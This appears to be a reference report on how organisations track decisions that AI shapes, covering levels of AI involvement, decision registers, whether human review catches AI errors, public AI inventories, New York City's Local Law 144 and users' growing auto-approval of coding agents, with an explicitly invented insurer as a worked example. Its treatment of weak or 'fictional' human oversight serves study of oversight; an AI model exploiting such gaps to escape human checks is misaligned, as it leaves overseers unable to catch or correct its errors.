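# Organisational visibility into AI-influenced decisions: what AI decides, whether people check it, and where concerns go

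## What leaders need to know about decisions that AI shapes

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to interview, which loans to grant and which insurance claims to pay. Sometimes a person reads a summary the software wrote before deciding, and sometimes the software decides and nobody checks. An organisation has visibility into these decisions when its leaders know where and how much AI shapes them, whether the staff who check the AI catch its mistakes, and what happens after somebody notices a problem.

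Leaders can lose track of all this without anyone hiding it from them. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, explained to a working group of American state insurance regulators how this happens, according to draft minutes from NAIC (2026), the regulators' national association. A pilot works, more and more people use the tool, and the company realises only later that the process around it never caught up.

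Leaders need to track decisions first, and then the software behind them. An AI-influenced decision is a choice that has consequences for a person or the organisation and draws on an AI output, whether as information, a recommendation or the decision itself. The definition is deliberately broad. It includes a manager's decision not to promote an employee after reading an AI summary of staff feedback, though the manager would probably call that decision her own.

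### Five levels of AI involvement

How much of a decision AI makes can vary from nothing to everything. This reference uses five steps.

| Level of AI involvement | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| None | A person decides without any AI output | A shop manager looks at the rota and approves a day's leave |
| Informs | AI supplies information but proposes no outcome | A doctor reads an AI summary of a patient's notes, then chooses a treatment |
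| Recommends and a person decides | AI proposes an outcome, which takes effect only if a person accepts it | A bank's software proposes to refuse a loan, and a loan officer agrees or disagrees |
| Acts while a person supervises | The AI's choice takes effect by itself, and a named person watches and can stop or reverse it | A card issuer's software blocks suspicious payments while an analyst watches the blocks and can lift them |
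| Acts with no person assigned | The AI's choice takes effect and nobody has the job of watching | An online shop's software grants or refuses refunds on cheap items |

Leaders can tell "recommends" from "acts" by asking what happens if the person does nothing. In that case, the loan application waits, while the card stays blocked. The distinction between "informs" and "recommends" is less clear. A fraud score of 92 out of 100 is information, but if the screen turns red above 90 and staff habitually reject red cases, the score works as a recommendation.

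Scales like this go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). A newer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. It sorts them by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This works well for describing a product but less well for counting decisions. An agent with an "approver" asks for permission only in risky or failed cases, so a person makes some of the decisions and the agent makes the rest alone. Even at the top of that scale, a user can still monitor the agent, so an organisation also needs a level for decisions that nobody is assigned to monitor.

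A single process can also include decisions at different levels. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process in which AI scores and ranks the applicants, and only those above a threshold go forward to a selection meeting. The people in the meeting exercise real judgement, but over a list that AI has already cut. The applicants below the threshold drop out on the AI's assessment alone, and no person ever sees them. If the company files the whole process under "a person decides", it misclassifies every one of those rejections, because the level applies to each decision about each applicant.

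### An invented insurer

The worked example from here on is an invented insurer, and all its figures are invented too. It handles 100,000 claims a quarter, so one percentage point equals 1,000 claims. Claims are either small or large. AI pays some claims by itself. For the rest, it recommends an outcome, and an employee called a claims handler decides.

The claims that go to a handler are at the level "recommends and a person decides". The level of the other claims depends on whether a named person watches the automatic payments and can stop them, which the company may never have written down. Imsirovic placed AI agents that route and pay claims among the uses that need the strongest governance. He also said that insurers' agents are mostly still in early pilots, so if the insurer's system is an agent, the example is somewhat ahead of common practice.

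### The three things to find out

The insurer's leaders need to know their decision mix, meaning the share of the company's decisions at each level of AI involvement, and how it is changing. They need it broken down by type of decision and by what is at stake, because a company-wide average can hide important changes. If small claims greatly outnumber large ones, AI could take over most of the large ones and the average would barely move. Leaders also can't infer the stakes from the level of AI involvement. Imsirovic made a similar point about technical labels, noting that a simple predictive model is not automatically low-risk and an agent is not automatically unacceptable, because much depends on what the company uses it for.

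Leaders also need to know whether human review, in which a person examines an AI output and can change the result, corrects errors. The most readily available figure is usually the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. This rate alone shows little about whether review works. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality. The catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct, would distinguish between the two, but measuring it requires an independent way of knowing which outputs were wrong.

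Even a competent person assigned to check an AI system's output may miss its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when other evidence shows that it is wrong. This bias leads people to act on bad suggestions and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports it in both novices and experts.

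Finally, the leaders need to know whether a concern reaches someone with the authority to change or stop the system. The route it takes is called an escalation path. If a handler notices that the AI undervalues water damage, she can correct the claim in front of her, but the same fault will recur in other handlers' claims and, worse, in claims that the AI settles without a handler. Only someone who can change or stop the system can deal with those. Good review of single cases therefore does little for the rest of the 100,000 unless reviewers' concerns reach that person.

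### Why ordinary reports miss them

Most organisations that use AI seriously have some paperwork about it, typically a list of systems, some accuracy figures and a policy. An organisation can have all of these in good order and still be unable to say what its AI decides, whether people check those decisions, or where concerns go.

A system inventory counts tools, so the insurer's might contain a single line for its claims system. That line would be the same whether AI paid a hundred claims a quarter by itself or fifty thousand, and it wouldn't change if a manager widened the system's permissions. Imsirovic told the regulators that an inventory should make clear which decisions each system is involved in and how much the system can do on its own, which is much more than a name, an owner and a vendor.

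*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a scoring scheme for how far firms have taken up AI, includes a question on the fraction of recurring decisions that AI recommends or fully automates. The question is the right one, but each answer band combines the share of decisions with a level of AI involvement. The band for 10 to 30 per cent assumes that AI recommends and a person approves, while the band above 55 per cent assumes full automation. A firm where AI recommends on 70 per cent of decisions and automates none fits neither description, so share and level of involvement need to be recorded separately.

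Accuracy figures have a different fault: they describe the model, whereas customers live with what comes out after the reviewer has finished. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *w* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. If a person reviews every output, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 80 per cent of its errors without changing any correct outputs, 1 per cent of final decisions are wrong. If reviewers of the same model catch only 20 per cent of the errors and wrongly change 2 per cent of the correct outputs, 5.9 per cent of final decisions are wrong, which is worse than no review at all. The second case is plausible in principle, since *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human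 oversight itself introduced inaccuracies and biases.

The formula also assumes that reviewers see every output, but often they don't. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, although its experiment covered the routing of outputs and did not test the reviewers. If half of the wrong outputs never reach a reviewer, someone who catches 80 per cent of the rest corrects 40 per cent of all the wrong outputs. The leading AI laboratories are an extreme case, where people review only a tiny fraction of what AI agents do, according to estimates in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

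A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that republishes articles by law firms and other advisers, gives examples of policies that were written in good faith but are incomplete. One organisation requires approval, but its workflow makes approval automatic. In another, a committee has formal authority over high-risk systems but learns of them only once they are running. In a third, customers may contest a result but cannot reach anyone with the power to reconsider it. The last two organisations have an escalation path on paper, but a low count of concerns in the quarterly report would not reassure anyone who knew this, because concerns that people have nowhere to send are not counted.

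### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors have long dealt with the gap between a written rule and a working one, and their terms also apply to AI oversight. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, uses two tests. A control is any procedure meant to prevent or detect errors. Auditors test its *design effectiveness* by asking whether it would prevent or detect errors if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. They test its *operating effectiveness* by asking whether it runs as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

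Many AI policies and contracts include some version of the sentence "AI outputs are subject to human review", as the Mondaq commentary observes. The sentence doesn't specify who reviews the outputs, what they see, how long they have or whether they can reject an output without being penalised. The review procedure is therefore inadequate as designed. Even if everyone followed it exactly, an auditor could not work out whether it would catch errors, because there is hardly any procedure to follow.

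It would be better for the insurer to write that, before any large payment, a handler reads the claimant's documents, compares them with the AI's recommendation, and may change the outcome without a manager's consent. An auditor can assess that statement. The timing matters because a handler who reviews a claim after payment can discover a mistake but cannot prevent it. Even a well-written control may not operate in practice. In a busy month, for example, each handler might have several hundred claims to clear by the end of the day, and nobody might open the documents.

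A review can pass the auditors' test by running exactly as designed and still correct nothing, if the design only requires a person to click "approve". Gaube and colleagues close this gap by defining human oversight as effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "fictional human oversight" and conclude that a recorded review may be little evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped anything.

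The PCAOB's standard also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting the documents, and re-performing the control. Asking people is never enough by itself to conclude that a control is effective. For the insurer, the tests would be, in the same order, asking handlers whether they check the AI, sitting beside them for a morning, going through the log of approvals and changes, and having someone else decide a sample of the same claims from scratch.

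Much of the evidence of human review that insurers now offer seems to be the weakest kind. Imsirovic told the regulators that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. He said he mostly hears this in conversation and has not seen much documentation. He would like a company to be able to show a case where a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. That is a sensible minimum, but one such case shows only that review can work, not how often it does.

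Under the PCAOB's standard, concluding that a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works. If the insurer re-decided fifty claims and found that handlers had missed most of the AI's mistakes, its leaders would already have good reason to distrust the review. Finding no missed mistakes would be much weaker evidence that the review works, particularly if the AI had made only one or two mistakes in those claims.

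## Listing the decisions that AI shapes

To find out what AI decides, an organisation needs a decision register, a list with one entry for each kind of decision that AI influences. The insurer's claims system would need several entries, because the same software helps staff decide whether to pay a claim, how much to pay and whether to investigate it for fraud.

### Working from both ends

The best way to compile a register of AI-influenced decisions is to start with the decisions and leave software out of the conversation for as long as possible. The compiler goes from department to department and lists the decisions that have real consequences, such as whom to hire, which invoices to pay, which applications to refuse, what price to quote and when to release a product. The compiler then asks the people who make each decision to go through a few recent cases and show what they were looking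 at when they decided. Asking directly about AI is less reliable, because a manager may not think of a ranking on her screen as AI.

A separate list starts from the tools. The software inventory, contracts and invoices show what the organisation has bought, and usage logs show what staff open. For each tool, the person compiling the list finds out where its output goes and what people do with it.

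Comparing the list of tools with the list of decisions reveals gaps. If a tool matches no decision, either nobody uses it or the list of decisions is incomplete. If a decision matches no tool, it may not involve AI, or staff may be using a tool the organisation never bought. Both lists may also show that AI is involved in a decision but describe its role differently.

Suppose that 10,000 of the insurer's 100,000 quarterly claims are large. The claims managers say that a handler decides every one of them, but the payment log shows a handler's decision on only 9,000. AI paid the other 1,000 by itself, because last year somebody raised the limit for automatic payments to slightly above the amount at which a claim counts as large. The managers were describing the procedure as they last knew it. Nobody could have found the problem from the log alone either, because it doesn't record which payments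 a handler was supposed to see.

### What goes into an entry

Each entry covers one kind of decision at one level of AI involvement, so the insurer's large claims need two entries. This entry covers the 9,000 claims that handlers decide.

| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay a large claim, and how much |
| People affected | The claimant, and anyone else who depends on the payment, such as a tenant in a damaged house |
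| Volume | 9,000 a quarter |
| Level of AI involvement | Recommends and a person decides |
| Reversibility | A claimant can appeal against a refusal but may wait weeks for the money; the company rarely recovers an overpayment |
| Owner | Head of large claims |
| Named reviewer | The handler whose name is on the claim |
| Who can stop it | Director of claims operations, who can switch off the recommendations |
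| Date last checked | 30 September 2026, against the payment log |

The reversibility field helps determine how much care a decision needs. Deloitte, the consultancy, cites Amazon's distinction between one-way doors, which are decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse and call for a methodical approach, and two-way doors, which are reversible decisions that people can make quickly. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article on the trade site People Managing People, recommends sorting decisions this way before assigning anyone to them. Many decisions are easier to reverse for one outcome than for the other, so the entry should cover the reversibility of each.

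The owner answers for the decision's results but may not be able to stop the system, so the table has a separate field for the person who can. The reviewer's name shows only who is supposed to check the AI. For hiring, People Managing People suggests also asking how many times in the past six months a recruiter formally overruled the screening tool. The last field should hold the date on which somebody compared the entry with what really happens, since reopening and saving the form doesn't show that anyone checked it.

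The entry for the other 1,000 large claims would read "acts with no person assigned", with "none" in the reviewer field. That "none" is the most important information in the entry, and a compiler might lose it by naming the head of large claims to avoid an awkward gap.

### AI use that both lists miss

Some AI arrives inside software that the organisation bought for another purpose. A recruitment platform bought to store applications may start ranking them after an update, and the original contract won't mention it. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers to include these embedded features in their inventories, because Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell employees when they use AI for certain employment decisions. The compiler can ask each vendor in writing which features use AI and which are on by default, then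 check the answers against the organisation's own settings.

A large organisation may be unable to list every such feature. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), called it "impracticable" for federal agencies to report each use of AI in off-the-shelf products. Agencies instead certify that they have such uses and individually report only the high-impact ones. An organisation could use a similar arrangement, with one group entry for trivial uses and a full entry for each embedded feature that affects a consequential decision. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* gives estimated licence counts for its consolidated categories of use. An organisation shouldn't rely on licence counts alone, because they can't show whether anyone used the tool to make a decision.

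Unofficial use of chat assistants is harder to find. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her own phone leaves no invoice and no entry in the company's logs. Even on a work computer, the network log may record only that she visited the site. The compiler therefore has to ask staff, who are more likely to answer if the organisation promises not to punish them. An anonymous survey can show roughly how common the practice is, and interviews can connect it to particular decisions. Both should include senior staff, because an exercise that covered only front-line work would miss the decisions executives make with AI. In Deloitte's 2026 survey on human capital trends, 60 per cent of executives said they regularly use AI to support their decisions.

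The list can also miss memos that AI drafted and a person signed. Say a regional manager asks a chat assistant to turn some sales figures into a paper on a struggling branch, and the draft recommends closing it. She edits the wording, agrees with the conclusion and sends the paper to the board. The file looks like her work, even though AI proposed the closure. The memo template can include a question about whether AI supplied facts, proposed the conclusion or only tidied the prose. Some authors will answer carelessly, so whoever compiles the list should also go through earlier drafts with a few of them.

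Finally, one AI's output can feed into another. The insurer might buy a fraud tool that scores each claim, and its claims system might use that score when it recommends a refusal. The handler sees only the recommendation. If the fraud tool starts giving high scores to everyone in one postcode, the handler can't see where the problem began, and a register that lists only the claims system won't help her. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about hiring, where automated tools are often interconnected and an audit of one alone is incomplete. To find these chains, the compiler follows each tool's output until it leads to a result for somebody, and records every tool on the way. Cases that leave the chain early, such as claims sent straight to investigators because of a high fraud score, need their own entries.

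### How complete public registers are

Several governments publish lists of the AI they use. The largest discussed here is the US federal inventory, which lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article reports a 105 per cent increase from 1,757 uses in 2024. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from Brookings, a Washington research institute, counts 41 agencies and a 69 per cent increase. The lower growth figure matches the 2024 total of roughly 2,133 uses given in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The 1,757 figure may be an earlier count of the same inventory.

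It is also unclear how much of the growth is new AI. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory at Brookings, told the news site FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA". NASA's list grew by about 2,260 per cent to 425 uses, and that growth makes up more than a quarter of the total increase when measured from the higher 2024 baseline. Brookings notes that agencies compile their own entries and that some offices are unsure what to report. The inventory also counts uses of AI, not the decisions they affect.

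Agencies marked 445 of the 2025 uses, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. In 2024 they had marked 351, or 16.5 per cent, under an older label for uses that affected people's rights or safety. The old label covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the new one covers AI that serves as the "principal basis" for it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of these, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it, including tools that help FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency could drop the label on that ground without changing how its staff used the tool.

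Agencies often leave entries incomplete even for the uses they mark as high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the risk-management information that OMB requires.

The UK takes a narrower approach. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for a published record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public. According to the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public, but only recommended for the rest of the public sector. When an MP asked in early 2026 whether there was a register of AI systems across government, the minister pointed to this standard (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

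The number of records rose quickly once the standard became mandatory. There were 59 by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). A later account on the OECD's AI policy site, *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, puts the total at 125 and reports that the government met its target of publishing a record for every tool in scope. The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded the public bodies attached to them, so departments could meet it without having found every tool they use.

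The Dutch government's algorithm register and New York City's oversight of its agencies likewise rely on public bodies to report their own algorithms. A 2026 follow-up audit by New York State's Comptroller found that the city still has no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### New York City's Local Law 144

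New York City has also asked private employers to declare their AI, and the results are better documented. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen candidates for a job or employees for promotion. Employers that use one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool is used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

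Whether a tool is covered therefore depends on how an employer describes its own hiring process, and each employer makes that judgement itself. Imagine two companies that buy the same scoring software. One makes the score half of a candidate's total, with the interview and references counting for a quarter each, so the law applies. The other gives all three equal weight on paper, so the law doesn't apply, even if its recruiters never interview anyone with a low score.

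*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers disclosed a few months after the law took effect. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (5 per cent) had posted an audit.

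The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing document, including that the employer used no such tool, had decided its tool fell outside the law, or had notified candidates by email. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no document can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

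By November 2024, a longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had found more audits, 116 in 44 reports, but it found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 per cent of these companies use applicant-tracking software. The comparison is suggestive at best, because some of that software does nothing the law covers.

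The city was poorly placed to find out more. The State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper. The city mostly waited for complaints and received two in that period, the local news site Hoodline (2026) reports. When the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department in charge. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even a perfect hotline would have had limited value, because applicants who don't know that an employer uses a tool are unlikely to complain about it.

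The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt point out that the 32 came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The review could therefore assess the quality of those audits but couldn't find employers that had declared nothing. Given that limit, it is unsurprising that the city saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, as it told the auditors. The city accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Its approach to enforcement may change, though. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more staff and a tougher approach, and advises companies to list their hiring tools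 now.

Self-classification leads to undercounting because employers mostly have an incentive to decide that their tools aren't covered. Deciding that a tool is covered means paying for an audit every year and publishing figures that a rejected candidate's lawyer could use. An employer avoids both if it decides that the tool is one factor among several, and outsiders then can't distinguish it from a company with no such tool.

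*Null Compliance* mentions an exception, an employer that posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Some employers have stopped using these tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), so some audits are missing because there is no AI to audit, though nobody knows how many. Other places are nevertheless adopting similar tests. National Law Review reports that a Connecticut law taking effect in October 2027 covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision.

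The insurer's register could miss most of its large claims in the same way. If asked whether AI "substantially" assists the handlers, the head of large claims could say no, truthfully pointing out that they also read the claimant's documents. The register would then omit 9,000 decisions a quarter and list only the 1,000 that AI pays by itself. The compiler should instead ask whether a decision drew on any AI output, which the claims system's records can usually show. The field for level of involvement then records how much the AI contributed, and someone from outside the department can check that entry against real cases.

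## Measuring the mix of decisions and how it changes

Each entry in the insurer's register has a volume and a level of AI involvement, so the insurer can calculate its decision mix by adding up the volumes at each level. The totals depend on what it counts as one decision, and each entry's level is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

### Choosing what to count

The insurer could count cases, actions or tasks. A case is one matter with an outcome for somebody, such as a claim. An action is a single step that software or a person takes in handling a case, such as looking up a policy. A task is a kind of work, such as estimating the cost of repairs, and it counts once no matter how often anyone does it.

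Suppose AI pays 34,000 of a quarter's 100,000 claims by itself and handlers decide the other 66,000. Each claim involves ten logged actions. AI takes all ten on the claims it pays by itself and nine on the claims a handler decides. Counted by case, AI decides 34 per cent. Counted by action, it does 934,000 of a million, or 93 per cent. The company might also divide the work into five tasks: registering the claim, checking the policy, estimating the damage, choosing the outcome and writing to the claimant. Counted by task, AI's share is 80 per cent, because choosing the outcome is the only task it doesn't do unaided on every claim.

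The case is the right unit for a report about decisions because only a count of cases shows how many claimants received an outcome that no handler chose. A count of actions is useful for other questions, such as how many times an AI agent could have deleted a file.

The number of AI actions can also change when the amount of work stays the same. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, splits a job into many small requests to the model. Each request gets its own task label, according to the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). A company that switched to a tool built this way could record far more AI actions while AI finished the same number of jobs.

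Counting hours doesn't measure the mix of decisions any better. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents working interactively with the company's staff put in six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Neither ratio is a share of decisions, because an agent can work for an hour on something that leads to a single decision, or to none.

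Fraud referrals have their own entries in the register, and the insurer should calculate their mix separately, because routine payments far outnumber the few thousand referrals and would dominate a combined total. The figures below cover only decisions about whether to pay a claim and how much.

### Taking the level from the logs

A job description shows only who is supposed to decide a claim, so the insurer needs four facts to find out who did: when the AI produced its output, when the outcome took effect, which account put it into effect, and whether anyone opened the claim file before then.

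If the outcome took effect before any person did anything, AI acted by itself, and the duty rota shows whether a named person was assigned to watch. If a person had to act first, AI recommended if its output proposed an outcome and informed if it didn't.

Status labels and logs can be misleading. Some systems might mark a claim "awaiting review" and then pay it after 48 hours unless somebody objects. That payment needs no human action, so it belongs under "acts". Software may also work through an employee's account, so that 600 claims it approved at three in the morning are logged as a handler's approvals. A handler can also accept 400 recommendations with one click. Those claims belong under "recommends and a person decides", since each waited for her decision, but the insurer should count bulk acceptances separately.

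Some decisions leave too little evidence to classify, such as those a handler made with a chatbot on her own phone. The insurer can estimate how common these are from the interviews and surveys it used for the register, and report them as "unknown". Counting them as "none" would understate AI's role.

### The insurer's first and fourth quarters

In the register, the insurer set the cut-off for large claims at an amount that about 10,000 claims a quarter exceeded, which left a lot of money in the "small" group. To measure the mix, it uses a lower cut-off and keeps it the same every quarter.

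| Claims | First quarter | Paid by AI alone | Fourth quarter | Paid by AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60,000 | 30,000 (50%) | 80,000 | 40,000 (50%) |
| Large | 40,000 | 4,000 (10%) | 20,000 | 4,000 (20%) |
| All | 100,000 | 34,000 (34%) | 100,000 | 44,000 (44%) |

AI's share rose by 10 percentage points. This could be because the company received more of the claims that AI usually pays, or because AI now pays a larger proportion of the same types of claim. The first may need no response, but the second is a change in how the company makes decisions.

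A standard calculation separates them. Let *w* be a claim type's share of all claims, and *r* the share of that type that AI pays alone. The overall share is the sum of *w* × *r* across the types, and its change splits exactly into two sums:

change in overall share = Σ (change in *w* × average *r*) + Σ (average *w* × change in *r*)

The averages are taken over the two quarters. The first sum is the effect of the change in claim types. The share of claims that were small rose by 20 points, and AI pays 50 per cent of small claims, which adds 10 points. The share that were large fell by 20 points, and AI paid an average of 15 per cent of large claims, which subtracts 3 points. The net effect is an increase of 7 points.

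The second sum is the effect of more delegation. AI's share of small claims didn't change, so they contribute nothing. Its share of large claims rose by 10 points, and large claims averaged 30 per cent of the total, so they contribute 3 points.

The insurer could instead weight the rise in delegation by the large claims' share in a single quarter. The result would be 4 points using the first quarter's share and 2 points using the fourth's. Using the average share gives both quarters equal weight and leaves no remainder.

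The insurer should report AI's share of large claims alongside the split, because that share doubled and "three points out of ten" may make the change sound minor.

The doubling in AI's share of large claims may not mean that the insurer delegated more to AI. AI paid 4,000 large claims in both quarters, while the number that handlers decided fell from 36,000 to 16,000. If half of the first quarter's large claims had come from a storm, and storm claims always went to a handler, AI would have paid 4,000 of the other 20,000, or 20 per cent, the same rate as in the fourth quarter. Listing storm claims as a separate type would then attribute the whole 10-point rise to the change in claim types rather than to delegation. The insurer should try a finer breakdown before it reports that it has delegated more to AI.

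Anthropic (2026) published a split of this kind for its own products in the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, which rates the AI's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher than the company's chat and Cowork products. About a third of the gap comes from a different mix of outputs, and the other two thirds from people delegating more when they ask for the same kind of output. For example, when the output is a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt.

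### Counting the money as well

Suppose small claims average $1,000 and large ones $10,000. AI alone would then have settled $70 million of the $460 million claimed in the first quarter, or 15 per cent, and $80 million of the $280 million claimed in the fourth quarter, or 29 per cent. AI's share by value is lower than its share by number of claims, but the share by value almost doubled between the two quarters.

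These figures assume that the large claims AI pays are of average size for that group. They are probably smaller, so the insurer should add up the actual amounts. It should also use the amount claimed rather than the amount paid, because a refused claim would otherwise count as zero, however much it mattered to the claimant.

Many decisions, such as those in hiring or medical triage, have no price. An organisation can sort these cases into a few bands by how serious and how reversible the outcome is, and report the mix within each band. A single weighted score hides too much. In its research on the labour market, Anthropic gives fully automated uses of AI full weight and collaborative uses half, then weights tasks by the time workers spend on them. That may suit a study of whole occupations. But if the insurer adopted the half weight, a department where AI makes a recommendation on every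 claim would get the same 50 per cent score as one where AI pays half the claims alone and has no part in the rest.

### Changes that nobody decided on

An organisation's mix can change without any manager choosing to change it, sometimes because of a setting. The insurer's system gives each recommendation a confidence score out of 100 and pays without a handler when the score is above 95. During a backlog, an engineer lowers this threshold to 90, and nobody remembers to put it back. AI's share of payments jumps that day. The scores look the same as before, and all the additional automatic payments have scores between 90 and 95. The jump is obvious in a weekly series, but a quarterly average makes it look like a gradual trend.

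A model update can produce a similar jump with the threshold still at 95. If the new version gives higher scores to the same sort of claim, more claims pass the threshold. The jump then occurs on the release date, often in several types of claim at once, and the whole distribution of scores shifts. The insurer can confirm the cause by running a fixed set of old claims through both versions. It can do this only if it records the model version with every decision, and a vendor that updates its software remotely may not announce the change.

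When a reviewer stops opening claims, the measured mix of decisions doesn't change, because the claims still wait for her to accept them and so still count as "recommends and a person decides". Instead, the share of claims accepted unopened rises, the time spent on each claim falls, and the override rate usually falls too. These changes tend to appear gradually, and in one reviewer's figures before the department's, so the insurer needs to track them for each reviewer. It should report claims accepted unopened as a separate line, because in practice they are close to claims that AI decides alone. It also needs a separate test of whether the reviewers who do open claims catch the AI's mistakes.

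The volume of AI output alone can push people into this. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If output doubles again and reviewers have no more time, some of it will go unread whatever the policy requires.

Organisations have to measure often enough to detect such changes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude went from leading under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Yearly figures would be far too infrequent for a company changing that fast. Monthly figures, with a weekly check on high-stakes decisions, seem a sensible starting point for most organisations.

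### How people hand over more as they gain experience

Individual staff can also delegate more by changing their own settings. The best public evidence of this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with about 750 sessions.

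In this report's terms, those sessions moved from "recommends and a person decides" to "acts while a person supervises", provided the user was still watching. An employer whose staff followed the same pattern would see its mix of decisions change even if its policy stayed the same. However, the comparison is partly between different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was running several a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

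More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The news site The Decoder concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit the data, because the rate nearly doubled but more than 90 per cent of turns still ran without an interruption.

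Users interrupt Claude for several reasons, so an interruption doesn't prove that they caught a mistake. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input.

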